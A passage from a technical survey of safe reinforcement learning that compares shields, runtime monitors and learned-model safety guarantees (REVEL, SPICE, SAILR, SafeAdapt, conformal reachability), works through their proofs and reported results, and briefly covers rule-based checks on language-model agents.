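- ε is an upper bound on the projection error, the distance between the shield that the projection finds and the one that an exact projection would find.
- β is an upper bound on the sampling bias, a systematic error in the network's gradient that averaging over more samples does not remove.
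- ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield acts at a given step.
- L_J limits how quickly the gradient of J can change from one policy to another. (The paper's appendix also uses the symbol for how quickly J itself can change.)
- O hides constant factors.

Most of this comes from PROPEL's analysis. Verma and colleagues assume that J is convex, so that the gap between the current program's cost and the best program's cost is at most the slope at the current program times the distance between the two. They then track how each iteration changes the divergence from the best program. Summed over all iterations, these changes mostly cancel and leave only the starting divergence, plus what the errors add. Writing Δ for the largest distance between two programs, and L_R and α for constants that describe R, they get

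regret ≤ L_R Δ²/(ηT) + εL_R Δ/η + η(σ² + L_J²)/α + βΔ.

A larger learning rate shrinks the terms for the starting distance and the projection error but amplifies noise. Setting η = √((1/T + ε)/σ²) balances these effects and gives σ√(1/T + ε) + β, up to constants.

More iterations help only until the projection error dominates. With ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.141 after 100 iterations and 0.1005 after 10,000, and it cannot fall below 0.1. The error from the bias β does not shrink, because each iteration can add as much as βΔ to the total regret, and dividing the total by T still leaves as much as βΔ.

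The term in ζ is there for the same reason. Whenever the shield acts, the network's gradient for that step is zero, even though the full policy's gradient may not be. This error is systematic, so more samples or iterations do not average it out. It shrinks only if the monitor rejects fewer proposals. Better shields with larger invariants might achieve that, but the theorem takes ζ as given and does not prove that it falls during training.

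The published proof of this term has a gap. It defines Z as 1 when the network acts and 0 when the shield acts, and writes the network's gradient as the full gradient times the average of Z, plus a covariance. It bounds the covariance by a constant that does not depend on ζ, then drops that constant in the last line. As printed, the argument would allow a large bias even if the shield almost never acted. A more direct argument can close the gap. The two gradients differ only on steps where the shield acts, so if no step contributes more than K to the gradient, they differ by at most Kζ. The proof already includes an argument that such a constant K exists. The bound on the bias is then still proportional to ζ, but with K in place of L_J.

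Verma and colleagues also prove a version that uses numbers of training runs in place of ε and β. The projection error falls as more runs are used for imitation, and the bias falls as more are used to estimate the gradient. This version assumes a finite set of actions, which the agent tries uniformly at random, and programs that are differentiable in their parameters. Their racing controllers have continuous actions, though, and an agent that must stay safe cannot choose its actions uniformly at random. For PROPEL's practical update, which scales the network's output by λ, they derive a bound of order λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L², where L again limits how quickly the gradient changes. The λ²L² term is another bias that does not depend on T.

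### What the bounds assume

If the cost is convex, averaging the actions of two policies in every state gives a policy whose cost is no higher than the average of their costs. This often fails in control problems. In one of REVEL's test problems, a robot starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the upper right, with a forbidden box in between. One good policy goes up and then right, and another goes right and then up, but their average heads diagonally into the box. If the cost includes a penalty for hitting the box, the average policy is worse than either. Verma and colleagues note that other analyses of this type let errors accumulate over the iterations, and that theirs avoids this partly by assuming a convex cost.

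The policies are also assumed to form a vector space, so sums and multiples of policies must be policies too. This suits PROPEL, where a combined policy is a sum, but not guarded policies. A guarded policy may drive forward by 1.8 at d = 3, but twice that policy would drive 3.6, through the wall and beyond the vehicle's limits. Anderson and colleagues also assume that the distance between any two policies is bounded. Taken literally, this conflicts with the vector space assumption, because multiplying a nonzero policy by ever larger numbers takes it arbitrarily far from the others. A bounded convex set of policies would be a more sensible assumption. Guarded policies that share an invariant form a convex set in the vehicle example, because the accepted actions at each distance form an interval. They may not form one when there is an obstacle in the middle of the state space, because two accepted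 actions may pass it on different sides and their average may not be acceptable.

Even if every assumption held, the bound would apply to the shields g_1 to g_T, whereas REVEL returns the last lifted policy, h_T. The theorem does not prove that h_T does better than its shield, though one would expect it to, since training starts from a copy of the shield and tries to lower the cost. The theorem also describes a single gradient step per projection, while the implementation takes many and projects only five times per run, so T = 5 and 1/T is still 0.2.

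These problems affect only the claim about cost. The safety proof doesn't rely on convexity, vector spaces, accurate gradients or a small ζ. If the projection imitates the network badly, the new shield may be slow, but it still comes with an invariant that the verifier has checked. Even if no iteration improved the policy, the agent would remain safe throughout, provided that the worst-case model is correct and each handover starts inside the new invariant.

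### Results on ten control problems

The regret bound gives little information about realistic problems, so the case for updating the shield rests mainly on experiments. Anderson and colleagues used ten simulated problems. In four of them, a car drives to a set position under a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. In three, a robot or car steers around an obstacle. In the other three, a pendulum must swing up without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity, a car must follow another without hitting it, and a "mountain car" must rock back and forth to climb a hill without going over the crest on the other side.

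The worst-case models were hand-built and piecewise linear, and the safety properties were time-bounded. A guarded policy that starts anywhere in φ cannot violate the property within a fixed number of steps, whereas a true inductive invariant gives a guarantee with no time limit. The time-limited guarantee suits training in short episodes better than it suits a controller that has to run indefinitely.

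The experiments compared REVEL with three baselines. The first was DDPG, with a reward penalty for each safety violation. The second was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed for safe exploration but enforces only an expected-cost constraint. The third was a version of REVEL that kept the original shield fixed. Each run lasted between 100,000 and 400,000 steps and was repeated with five random seeds. The table gives average violations per run for DDPG and CPO, and REVEL's training time in seconds.

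| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Network updates (s) | Shield updates (s) | Shield share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| road | 0 | 0 | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |
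| obstacle2 | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
| acc (car following) | 4 | 673 | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |

DDPG and CPO each violated safety in eight of the ten problems. Although CPO is designed to satisfy safety constraints, it was not consistently safer than DDPG. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per 100,000-step run, about a hundred times as many as DDPG.

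The published table of violations has no column for REVEL, whose safety rests on the proof. The proof assumes that the hand-built models contain everything the simulators can do and that the code implements the monitor correctly. A measured count of zero violations would have been evidence for both assumptions.

REVEL's safety did not generally reduce its performance much. It was competitive with DDPG or better on seven problems and slightly worse on two. Against CPO, it was better on four and slightly worse on two. Only the comparison with the fixed shield tests the projection, because both versions have a guarded network and differ only in whether the shield is updated. REVEL beat the fixed shield on four of the ten problems, with a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. On the other six, Anderson and colleagues claim no advantage for updating the shield.

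The trained agents' paths suggest where the gains come from. With a fixed shield, the robot in obstacle2 avoids the box but turns sharply where the shield overrides its action, while REVEL's path is smooth. In the car-following problem, the agent with the fixed shield brakes earliest. REVEL's agent closes the gap faster and brakes later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO agents hit the car in front.

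### The cost of updating the shield

Shield updates took between 4.9% and 96.5% of the training time. Anderson and colleagues give an average of 87%, excluding pendulum and car following, the two problems with the simplest safety properties. Including them lowers the average to 71%. On noisy-road-2d, the five shield updates took about seven hours, or 85 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for all the network training. Moving from one dimension to two roughly doubled the time for shield updates in both the noisy and the noise-free road problems. A fixed shield needs none of this computation, so the updates brought little benefit on the six problems without a reported gain.

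Anderson and colleagues suggest incremental verification for future work, which would reuse earlier proofs instead of starting again. They expect that verification requiring less computation would also make more expressive shields practical.

Some of the computation goes into searching for a policy to verify. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) speeds up PROPEL's projection by starting from the previous program and editing parts of it. In a test of reconstructing programs from examples, one search with edits of depth five evaluated about as many programs as twenty successive searches of depth four. On a pendulum task, four rounds of imitation produced a short program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols and performed only slightly better. The paper proposes the full loop of training and projection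 but does not test it, and its programs have no safety proofs, so the speedup does not extend to verification.

Feng and colleagues' parametric shields don't need repeated verification, because one proof covers every possible value of the bounds. But an expert has to find an invariant that works for the whole family of models, and the shield can only improve in ways the expert has written into it. REVEL's projection, by contrast, can derive a new piecewise linear controller from the network's behaviour.

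*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea of a verified parameter box to the network itself. An agent trained to be safe on one task may become unsafe on it when it learns another. To prevent this, they start from a network that is safe on the first task and compute the largest box they can find around its weights in which every network is also safe on that task. They then train on the second task as usual, but clip every weight back into the box after each update. A single certificate therefore covers all later updates, whereas REVEL recomputes its box at every fitting step.

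The certificate relies on a condition that a verifier can check over a whole box of weights. Suppose that three of four actions are safe in some state. If the network gives them a combined probability of more than 3/4, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The certificate therefore only protects an agent that always takes its most probable action.

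On a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, all the methods that trained further learned the second task perfectly. When returned to the first task, the agent was safe in only 10% of episodes after ordinary training, 60% with a standard method against forgetting, and 100% with the box. But Anisimov and colleagues have to list every state in which some action is unsafe, so the states and actions must be finite, and their tests used small grids. They also assume that every such state has an action that is safe for the next step, which isn't true of a car travelling too fast to brake in time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task.

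Other recent work makes shields more flexible in what they enforce. *Follow the STARs* (2025) constructs shields for ω-regular specifications, which describe infinite runs and can require an agent to keep returning to a place as well as to avoid danger. The specification can change while the agent is running.

REVEL can replace its shield repeatedly without weakening the guarantee because it checks each new shield against the same fixed worst-case model. Updates based on data are harder to certify. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to estimate a set in which the agent can remain for N steps with at least a chosen probability. Their confidence guarantee applies to one evaluation of a set fixed in advance. They call the procedure a practical template when the same data are used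 both to search for the set and to update the shield repeatedly, unless a further argument certifies the result. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield that learns as it goes also puts safety and exploration in conflict, because the agent has to explore actions that the current shield does not allow.

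## When the model behind the guarantee is learned

A shield's proof applies to the real system only if the worst-case model includes everything the real system can do. At d = 2, the vehicle's monitor accepts a forward drive of 0.7 because its model allows a disturbance of at most 0.2. If the true disturbance can reach 0.5, the vehicle may end up at 0.8, which is unsafe. At d = 1, the shield reverses the vehicle by 0.2, but the same disturbance could still leave it at 0.7, which is also unsafe.

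The vehicle can cope with this disturbance. With the shield a = 0.5(d − 2), the interval from 1 to 5 is an inductive invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5, and at d = 2 the monitor would accept a forward drive of at most 0.5. So the fault lies only in the model. But an engineer can't just assume a very large disturbance as a precaution. The vehicle reverses by at most 1 per step, so if the model allows disturbances above 1, no shield has an invariant and there is no safe policy to lift.

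REVEL's hand-built models take their bounds from known physics. Where nobody knows the physics well enough, the bounds have to come from data, which can't rule out rare events. If a gust of 0.5 occurs once in a thousand steps, a recording of 100 steps has a 90% chance of missing it. Methods that learn the model therefore offer a probabilistic guarantee.

### SPICE: checking actions against a learned model

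*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) removes REVEL's need for a hand-built model. Its method, SPICE, learns a model of the environment while the agent trains. The agent first acts at random, and SPICE fits a piecewise linear model to the recorded transitions. Training then alternates between ten real episodes and 70 simulated ones, and SPICE refits the model each time. The simulated episodes provide experience for training the policy. In the real episodes, SPICE uses the same model to check each action before the agent executes it.

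The check relies on weakest preconditions, an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to a number and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is that the number exceeds −1. In SPICE, the "program" is the environment model, the input is the current state with a sequence of actions, and the output is the states that follow. For each proposed action, SPICE performs three operations:

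1. It approximates the model near the current state and proposed action by a linear formula, x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ. Here x is the state, u is the action, and Δ is an unknown error whose components all lie between −ε and ε.
2. It starts from the requirement that the next H states are all safe and works backwards. At each stage it replaces the last remaining future state with the linear formula, using the least favourable value of Δ. The result is a condition on the next H actions.
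3. It finds a sequence of H actions that meets this condition and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The agent executes the first action, and the procedure starts again at the next state.

The paper illustrates this with a car travelling at 0.9 under a speed limit of 1. Each step changes the speed by 0.1a, plus an error of at most 0.01, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. In the worst case the next two speeds are 0.91 + 0.1a₀ and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁, and neither may exceed 1. The policy proposes a₀ = 1, which could take the speed to 1.01. The paper gives 0.8 as the corrected action, which is right if the car can't brake, because a₁ is then at least 0. If it can brake, the same conditions allow 0.9, followed by a₁ = −0.1.

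The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues makes a similar correction but looks only one step ahead. In this example, a one-step check would let a car without brakes accelerate by 0.9. The car could then reach the speed limit exactly, and it would exceed the limit at the next step whatever action the agent chose.

Obstacles make the calculation harder. If a robot has to avoid a rectangular box, its safe region consists of four overlapping pieces, one on each side of the box. A five-step plan then has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of pieces. SPICE avoids this growth by requiring the robot to stay within one piece for the whole plan, which leaves four small optimization problems. This rules out some safe plans, but the robot can still turn a corner by first entering the area where two pieces overlap.

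### What SPICE guarantees

SPICE's safety theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the learned model's prediction is within ε of the real next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent is then safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, for any i up to the horizon H. With δ = 0.001, this lower bound is 99.5% for five steps. If the same argument held for a whole 200-step episode, the bound would be 82%.

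The theorem also requires that the linear formula contain the learned model's prediction at every state the agent could reach within the horizon, and that a plan that passes the check exist at every step. An inductive invariant would ensure that a safe action always exists, but SPICE has none, so the second condition can fail. At 10 metres per second, the train from the earlier example needs 50 metres to stop, and it covers 37.5 of them in the first five seconds of braking. If the stopping point is 40 metres away, a check that looks five one-second steps ahead finds a plan without a violation, although the train can no longer stop in time. A few steps later, no plan passes, and SPICE uses a simple backup controller, which can't always keep the agent safe.

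The same paper proves a regret bound like REVEL's, with two extra terms. One grows with the model's inaccuracy, and the other grows with the difference between the policy that gathered the data and the policy in training. The proof takes the term for overridden actions from the REVEL paper, so it has the same gap described above.

### Violations in training

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig tested SPICE on REVEL's ten problems, with a horizon of five steps and nine random seeds. They compared it with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE that replaces the symbolic check with a "conservative safety critic", a neural network that learns to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. The policy draws new actions until the critic accepts one. The table shows the violations during training.

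| Problem | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc (car following) | 286 | 137 | 684 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on eight problems, and neither had any on the other two. Compared with the neural critic, SPICE had fewer violations on five problems and more on three. The paper reports that the critic had 3.77 times as many violations on average, using the geometric mean of the ratios. Most of that advantage comes from mountain-car and obstacle. Without them, the geometric mean over the other six problems with violations is 1.09, so SPICE's symbolic check was hardly safer than the neural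 critic on those six.

SPICE also had more than a thousand violations on each of three problems. REVEL's proof rules out violations on all ten problems if its hand-built models are right. SPICE's guarantee is weaker, but it needs no hand-built model and no initial shield, and its policies earned close to CPO's reward on most problems.

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig suggest two reasons why the critic sometimes did better. A linear formula can be a poor approximation to the environment, and a five-step check misses dangers further ahead that a critic can learn to anticipate. On several problems, though, violations increased again with long horizons, because the model's errors add up over the plan. In the speed-limit example, each extra step uses up 0.01 of the margin. With a horizon of 11, a car at speed 0.9 that can't brake has no plan that passes, so the backup controller takes over.

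The paper therefore names the linear approximation as the most important limitation. The approximation is accurate only near the current state, which keeps the horizon short and the safety property weak. A second limitation is that the first policy runs before any model exists, so nothing protects it. A cautious initial model, refined later, might help. Dalal and colleagues' method has the same problem at an earlier stage. They trained their safety model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and each episode ended at a time limit or at the first violation. Their report of no violations during training excludes these episodes.

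### Planning a return to a known safe set

One remedy for the short horizon is to require each plan to end in a state known to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a guarded lift this way. The learned model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state as a bell-shaped distribution that is wider where there is less data. The shield is a linear controller with a known invariant set.

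Before each action, the monitor predicts what would happen if the network acted once and the shield then took over for up to N steps. For each predicted step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with the required probability. The network may act if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the shield acts, and the previous check already showed that it can probably bring the system back to the invariant set.

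Each check has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the allowed error probability was 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee depends on the Gaussian process being well calibrated, meaning that its real errors match its predicted uncertainty, which holds with probability 1 − δ. It also assumes that the predicted distributions are Gaussian and that the shield's invariant set is correct for the real system. An engineer must therefore still know the system well enough to find that first safe set.

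At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli measured no violations on any of ten problems, though some occurred earlier, before the model was calibrated. On Hopper, the shield overrode the network at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward, so the lifted policy did no better than the linear controller.

### Bounding the model's error from data

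A Gaussian process is well calibrated only under assumptions about the system's smoothness and noise. Conformal prediction doesn't need these assumptions because it measures a finished model's errors on fresh data. For example, engineers could record 99 more steps of the vehicle and compute the model's error on each. If the 90th smallest error is 0.18, the error on the next step has at least a 90% probability of being at most 0.18, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. This works for any model and any noise, as long as the new step comes from the same process as the recorded ones. But it doesn't limit the size of the remaining 10% of errors, some of which could be 0.5.

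Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply this to whole runs of a neural policy. Their method trains the policy and the model together, then certifies the finished policy as follows:

1. From a starting state, the learned model predicts the next K states under the policy.
2. The real system runs from 1,000 starting states. Comparing these runs with their predictions gives a radius for each step, chosen so that a new run stays within all K radii of its prediction with probability at least 1 − α. In the experiments α is 0.1.
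3. For each of N = 2,000 new starting states, a verifier checks whether any state within the radius of the predicted one is unsafe, at any step. The starting state passes if there is none.

Choosing the radii takes a lot of data. The simplest method divides α equally among the steps. With K = 50, each step gets 0.002, and its radius is the second largest of the 1,000 recorded errors. Beyond 100 steps, even the largest recorded error is too small, so the calculation gives no finite radius. Another method scores each run by its largest weighted error and bounds that score instead. The two methods produced almost the same results in most of the experiments.

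If V is the set of starting states that pass, the theorem states that

Pr(safe at every step from 0 to K) ≥ (|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The square root allows for the 2,000 starting states having been unusually easy, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.030. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, so these settings can never certify more than about an 83% chance of a safe run.

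This probability covers one fixed policy run for K steps from starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test ones. It averages over those states, so a run from a particular state may be much riskier. It doesn't cover training, during which the policy explores without a monitor or shield. If the policy changes afterwards, the system visits different states and the model's errors may change, so calibration must be repeated with new runs. The method also assumes that the policy observes the full state, which Ma and colleagues name as the main open problem.

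The theorem needs the 90% coverage to hold for each starting state separately, but conformal prediction ensures it only on average across starting states. The runs that leave their radii could therefore all begin from states that passed. A bound that allows for this subtracts α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. Ignoring the factor for δ, this lowers the bound from 0.873 to 0.870 when every starting state passes, and from 0.42 to 0.37 when only half do.

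Ma and colleagues compared their method with five baselines in seven control settings. On cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, their policies had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. None of the baselines' policies had one beyond 20 steps. Two of the baselines also produced long guarantees for simulated quadrotors, but only because their policies had learned to stay almost in place.

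### From every run to most runs

REVEL's guarantee covers every run if its worst-case model is correct. With a learned model, the guarantee involves two probabilities. In Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the 10% risk on Hopper applies to each run separately, while δ is the probability that the data have produced a misleading model. Every run uses the same model, so a 5% chance of a misleading model doesn't mean that 5% of runs fail. There might be no failures, or, if the model is misleading, most runs might fail.

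The guarantee also weakens with time. An allowance of 0.0001 per step adds up to 1 after 10,000 steps, leaving no guarantee. A designer can shrink the allowance at each step so that the total always stays small, but then the monitor has to become stricter as the run continues.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the conditions under which the data were gathered, and lifting tends to change those conditions. The cautious shield a = 0.5(d − 2.4) keeps the vehicle around 2.4 from the wall, so most of its data come from there. A network trained to approach the wall takes the vehicle closer, perhaps onto a wet patch of floor where no data were gathered. Refitting the model during training, as SPICE does, reduces this problem, but the model can't account for the wet patch until the vehicle has reached it.

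REVEL's proof holds for any network, even an adversarial one. With a learned model, the proof still holds for any network only if the error bound holds for every state and action, as SPICE's theorem assumes. A low average error on recorded data is not enough, because the network may propose exactly the actions that the model gets wrong. Training in simulation can make this more likely if the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe and earns a high reward.

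### Rules for language-model agents

Some developers now use similar checks on language-model agents, whose actions include calls to software tools. Most of these checks depend more on formal rules than on a model of the environment. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets users write rules that block or change an action under stated conditions, and *ShieldAgent* (2025) checks actions by logical reasoning against a formal version of a safety policy. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a whole plan before the first tool call and reports no violations of the specified policies on its benchmarks. Such systems can at best guarantee that the agent follows the rules as formalized. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does learn a predictive model, a Markov chain fitted to records of the agent's past behaviour, and with enough records it can bound the error in the predicted risk. When the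 risk is too high, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, which reduced unsafe behaviour in simulated household tasks by 65%. *ProbGuard* is not a shield, because the agent can ignore the warning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) reviews the field and finds that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. It identifies writing the formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, at most 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

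## Whether the learned policy is safe without its shield

REVEL's safety proof covers the guarded policy, which combines the network, the monitor and the shield. The proof holds for any network, so it doesn't show that the network is safe on its own. Suppose the vehicle's network outputs a drive of 0.9 at d = 2 throughout training. The monitor rejects this every time, so the vehicle drives the shield's 0.3 instead and never enters the unsafe zone. Without the monitor and the shield, the vehicle drives the full 0.9 and may end up in the unsafe zone, 0.9 from the wall.

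Training may never correct the unsafe actions a network proposes, because rejected actions produce no gradient. A shield may also hide the forgetting of safe behaviour, as Anisimov and colleagues warn. REVEL's network starts as a near copy of the shield, and later training can undo that copying without causing any violations.

An engineer could leave the monitor in place. REVEL's monitor needs only a one-step check, but others need more computation. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that a monitor may rely on resources that exist only during training, such as heavy computation for planning. Some of their experiments used a planner as the monitor, and each training run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. With REVEL, an engineer could instead remove the monitor and run only the last shield from the projection step,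 which has its own safety proof, but the agent would then lose whatever the network does better than the shield.

Penalizing blocked actions doesn't always teach the network to act safely without the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained on a game with and without a shield. The shielded agents earned more reward during training. After 270,000 episodes, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield, and the one trained unshielded outperformed all the others. It had learned to avoid violations better than even the agents that received −100 for every blocked action. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because the penalty applies to actions that could lead to a violation later, which makes the connection to the violation itself harder to learn.

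*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that an agent relies too much on its shield if the shield disappears suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, which lets the agent make some mistakes and gradually experience the penalties for them. This proposal is meant for overly conservative shields, where entering some of the forbidden states is unfortunate but not dangerous.

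### Ending the episode when the monitor intervenes

SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, tries to teach the network to avoid interventions without exposing the agent to the danger. Its monitor uses a backup policy μ, a risk estimate Q̄ and a threshold η. Q̄(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state if it takes action a in state s and follows μ from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the same risk if μ chooses the first action too. The monitor blocks a if

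Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

and the agent then follows μ. The left side is called an advantage, although here a larger value means more risk.

Suppose μ is the vehicle's shield and the disturbance is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. At d = 2, the shield's own action carries no risk. Driving 0.9 leaves the vehicle in the unsafe zone with probability 0.25, so the advantage is 0.25, ignoring discounting. The monitor blocks this action if η = 0, as REVEL's does, but allows it if η = 0.3.

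Because the monitor subtracts the backup's own risk, it lets the learner try something else in states where the backup μ is certain to crash, since no action there is riskier than μ. A monitor that blocked every action above a fixed level of risk could block all of them in such a state and switch to μ, making a crash certain.

After an intervention, μ guides the real agent to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends at the blocked action with a reward of −1, so the learner also loses any later reward. A network that proposes 0.9 at d = 2 now does worse than one that proposes 0.8. REVEL's training lacks this signal. The shortened episodes form a surrogate decision process on which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train.

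### SAILR's guarantee after the monitor is gone

The main theorem concerns the learned policy π̂ when it runs alone:

risk(π̂) ≤ Q̄(d₀, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The risk is the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, so this is a form of chance constraint, not an invariance property. The first term on the right is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states. σ limits how optimistic Q̄ can be, since Q̄ can be at most σ below the value calculated by looking one step ahead at any state and action. ε is the difference in expected reward between π̂ and the best policy in the surrogate process.

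The proof has three steps:

1. While the monitor is active, each step adds at most σ + η to the backup's risk. Discounted over an endless run, these additions come to at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ).
2. Without the monitor, the agent behaves as before until π̂ first proposes an action that the monitor would have blocked. Removing the monitor therefore adds at most the probability of such a proposal.
3. The best policy in the surrogate process never makes such a proposal. Each one costs a penalty of 1, so a policy within ε of the best makes one with a discounted probability of at most ε.

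The third step fails if the monitor ever blocks every action in a state. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions "partial" if it always leaves the learner an alternative, and they show why this matters with an example. An agent can earn a reward of 1 by entering a dead end, where its only action leads to an unsafe state, or 0 by going elsewhere. Suppose the monitor intervenes only once the agent is in the dead end. With γ = 0.9, entering has a value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 0 for going elsewhere. The best policy in the surrogate process therefore enters the dead end, and it fails every time once the monitor is removed.

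A larger penalty would solve this example but not the general problem, because discounting shrinks late penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 after 500 steps counts for only 0.66. SAILR's rule avoids the problem if η is at least 0 and μ uses only actions available to the learner. The action with the lowest estimated risk is then never riskier than μ, so the monitor always permits it.

The theorem applies even when the dynamics are unknown, and the backup only has to be safe from the starting states. It does assume that an agent can't leave the unsafe states and earns no reward there. A bigger difficulty is that the theorem takes ε as given, and training a neural network provides no bound on ε.

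The settings in the experiments also weaken the guarantee. In one task, γ was 0.99, so the theorem multiplies σ + η by 100. One version of the monitor used η = 0.08, which makes the middle term at least 8. A probability is never more than 1, so the theorem gives no information about that version. At this discount, the bound is useful only if σ + η is well below 0.01.

The guarantee on reward has the same multiplier. π̂ loses at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε in reward compared with any chosen policy, where P is the discounted probability that the monitor would interrupt the chosen policy. If P is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the first term is 2, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

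### What happened when the monitor was removed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earns reward for moving fast around a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The other, the half-cheetah, earns reward for running forward but must keep part of its body within a range of heights. In both tasks, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and two other methods for constrained problems.

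One monitor for the half-cheetah looked a single step ahead and ended the episode if the predicted height was outside a slightly narrowed range. It allowed no violations during training, yet the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that its set of blocked actions was not partial, because a one-step check may reject every action when the robot is already falling, as in the dead-end example. Policies trained with a monitor that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it. A perfect safety record in training is therefore poor evidence that a policy will be safe without its monitor.

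An inaccurate model can also make the learned policy less safe. In another test, the monitor's model assumed the circling robot had half its true mass. When Q̄ counted only actual violations, violations became more frequent during training, and the learned policy became less safe and earned less reward. The monitor worked much better when Q̄ also included a penalty for coming close to the boundary, because it then intervened earlier.

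### Certifying a box of network weights

SAILR relies on training to make the network safe. SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues described earlier, starts with a network that is already safe and certifies a box of weights around it.

To compute the box, SafeAdapt needs a list of the critical states, which are states where some action is unsafe. An engineer can write a rule such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe", and a program can then use it to produce the list without a full model of the dynamics. The list includes critical states that the current policy never visits, since an updated policy may take a different route and reach them.

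Interval bound propagation then runs each listed state through the network with an interval in place of every weight, which gives an interval for each action's score. In the simplest case, there are two actions, and their scores are the adjustable weights. The safe action scores 2 and the unsafe one scores 0. If each weight can change by up to α, the safe score can fall to 2 − α while the unsafe one rises to α. The safe action stays ahead as long as α is less than 1, so the box can extend almost 1 in either direction from each weight's current value.

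A real network has many weights, each with its own width α. SafeAdapt maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these widths, which maximizes the volume of the box. The constraint is the earlier test on the combined probability of the safe actions, with one threshold for all critical states. That threshold is M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.

This test rejects some safe networks. With M = 3 the threshold is 0.75, even in a state with only one safe action, where anything above 0.5 would be enough. The intervals also loosen as they pass through more layers, so a deeper network may get a smaller box.

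In the frozen-lake test described earlier, ordinary training on a second task made the agent unsafe in most episodes of the first. Its network still chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states, so the mistakes must have been on the route it usually took. In another grid world, where the agent has to avoid poisoned apples, the network chose safely in an average of 93% of critical states after ordinary training, but every test episode was safe, so testing by episodes would have missed the mistakes. With the box, the network chose safely in 100% of critical states in both environments. This was also true on frozen lakes of up to eight by eight squares, although performance on the second task fell slightly on the largest.

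A guarded lift does not supply the safe network that SafeAdapt needs, because the monitor may have been correcting the network's actions. As future work, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels for unsafe actions from a shield in the broader sense, one that decides which actions are allowed. A network that passed a test based on these labels would never propose an action that the shield blocks, so removing the shield would not change its behavior. The labels could also reflect dangers several steps ahead, which the present ones don't.

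### Verifying the network directly

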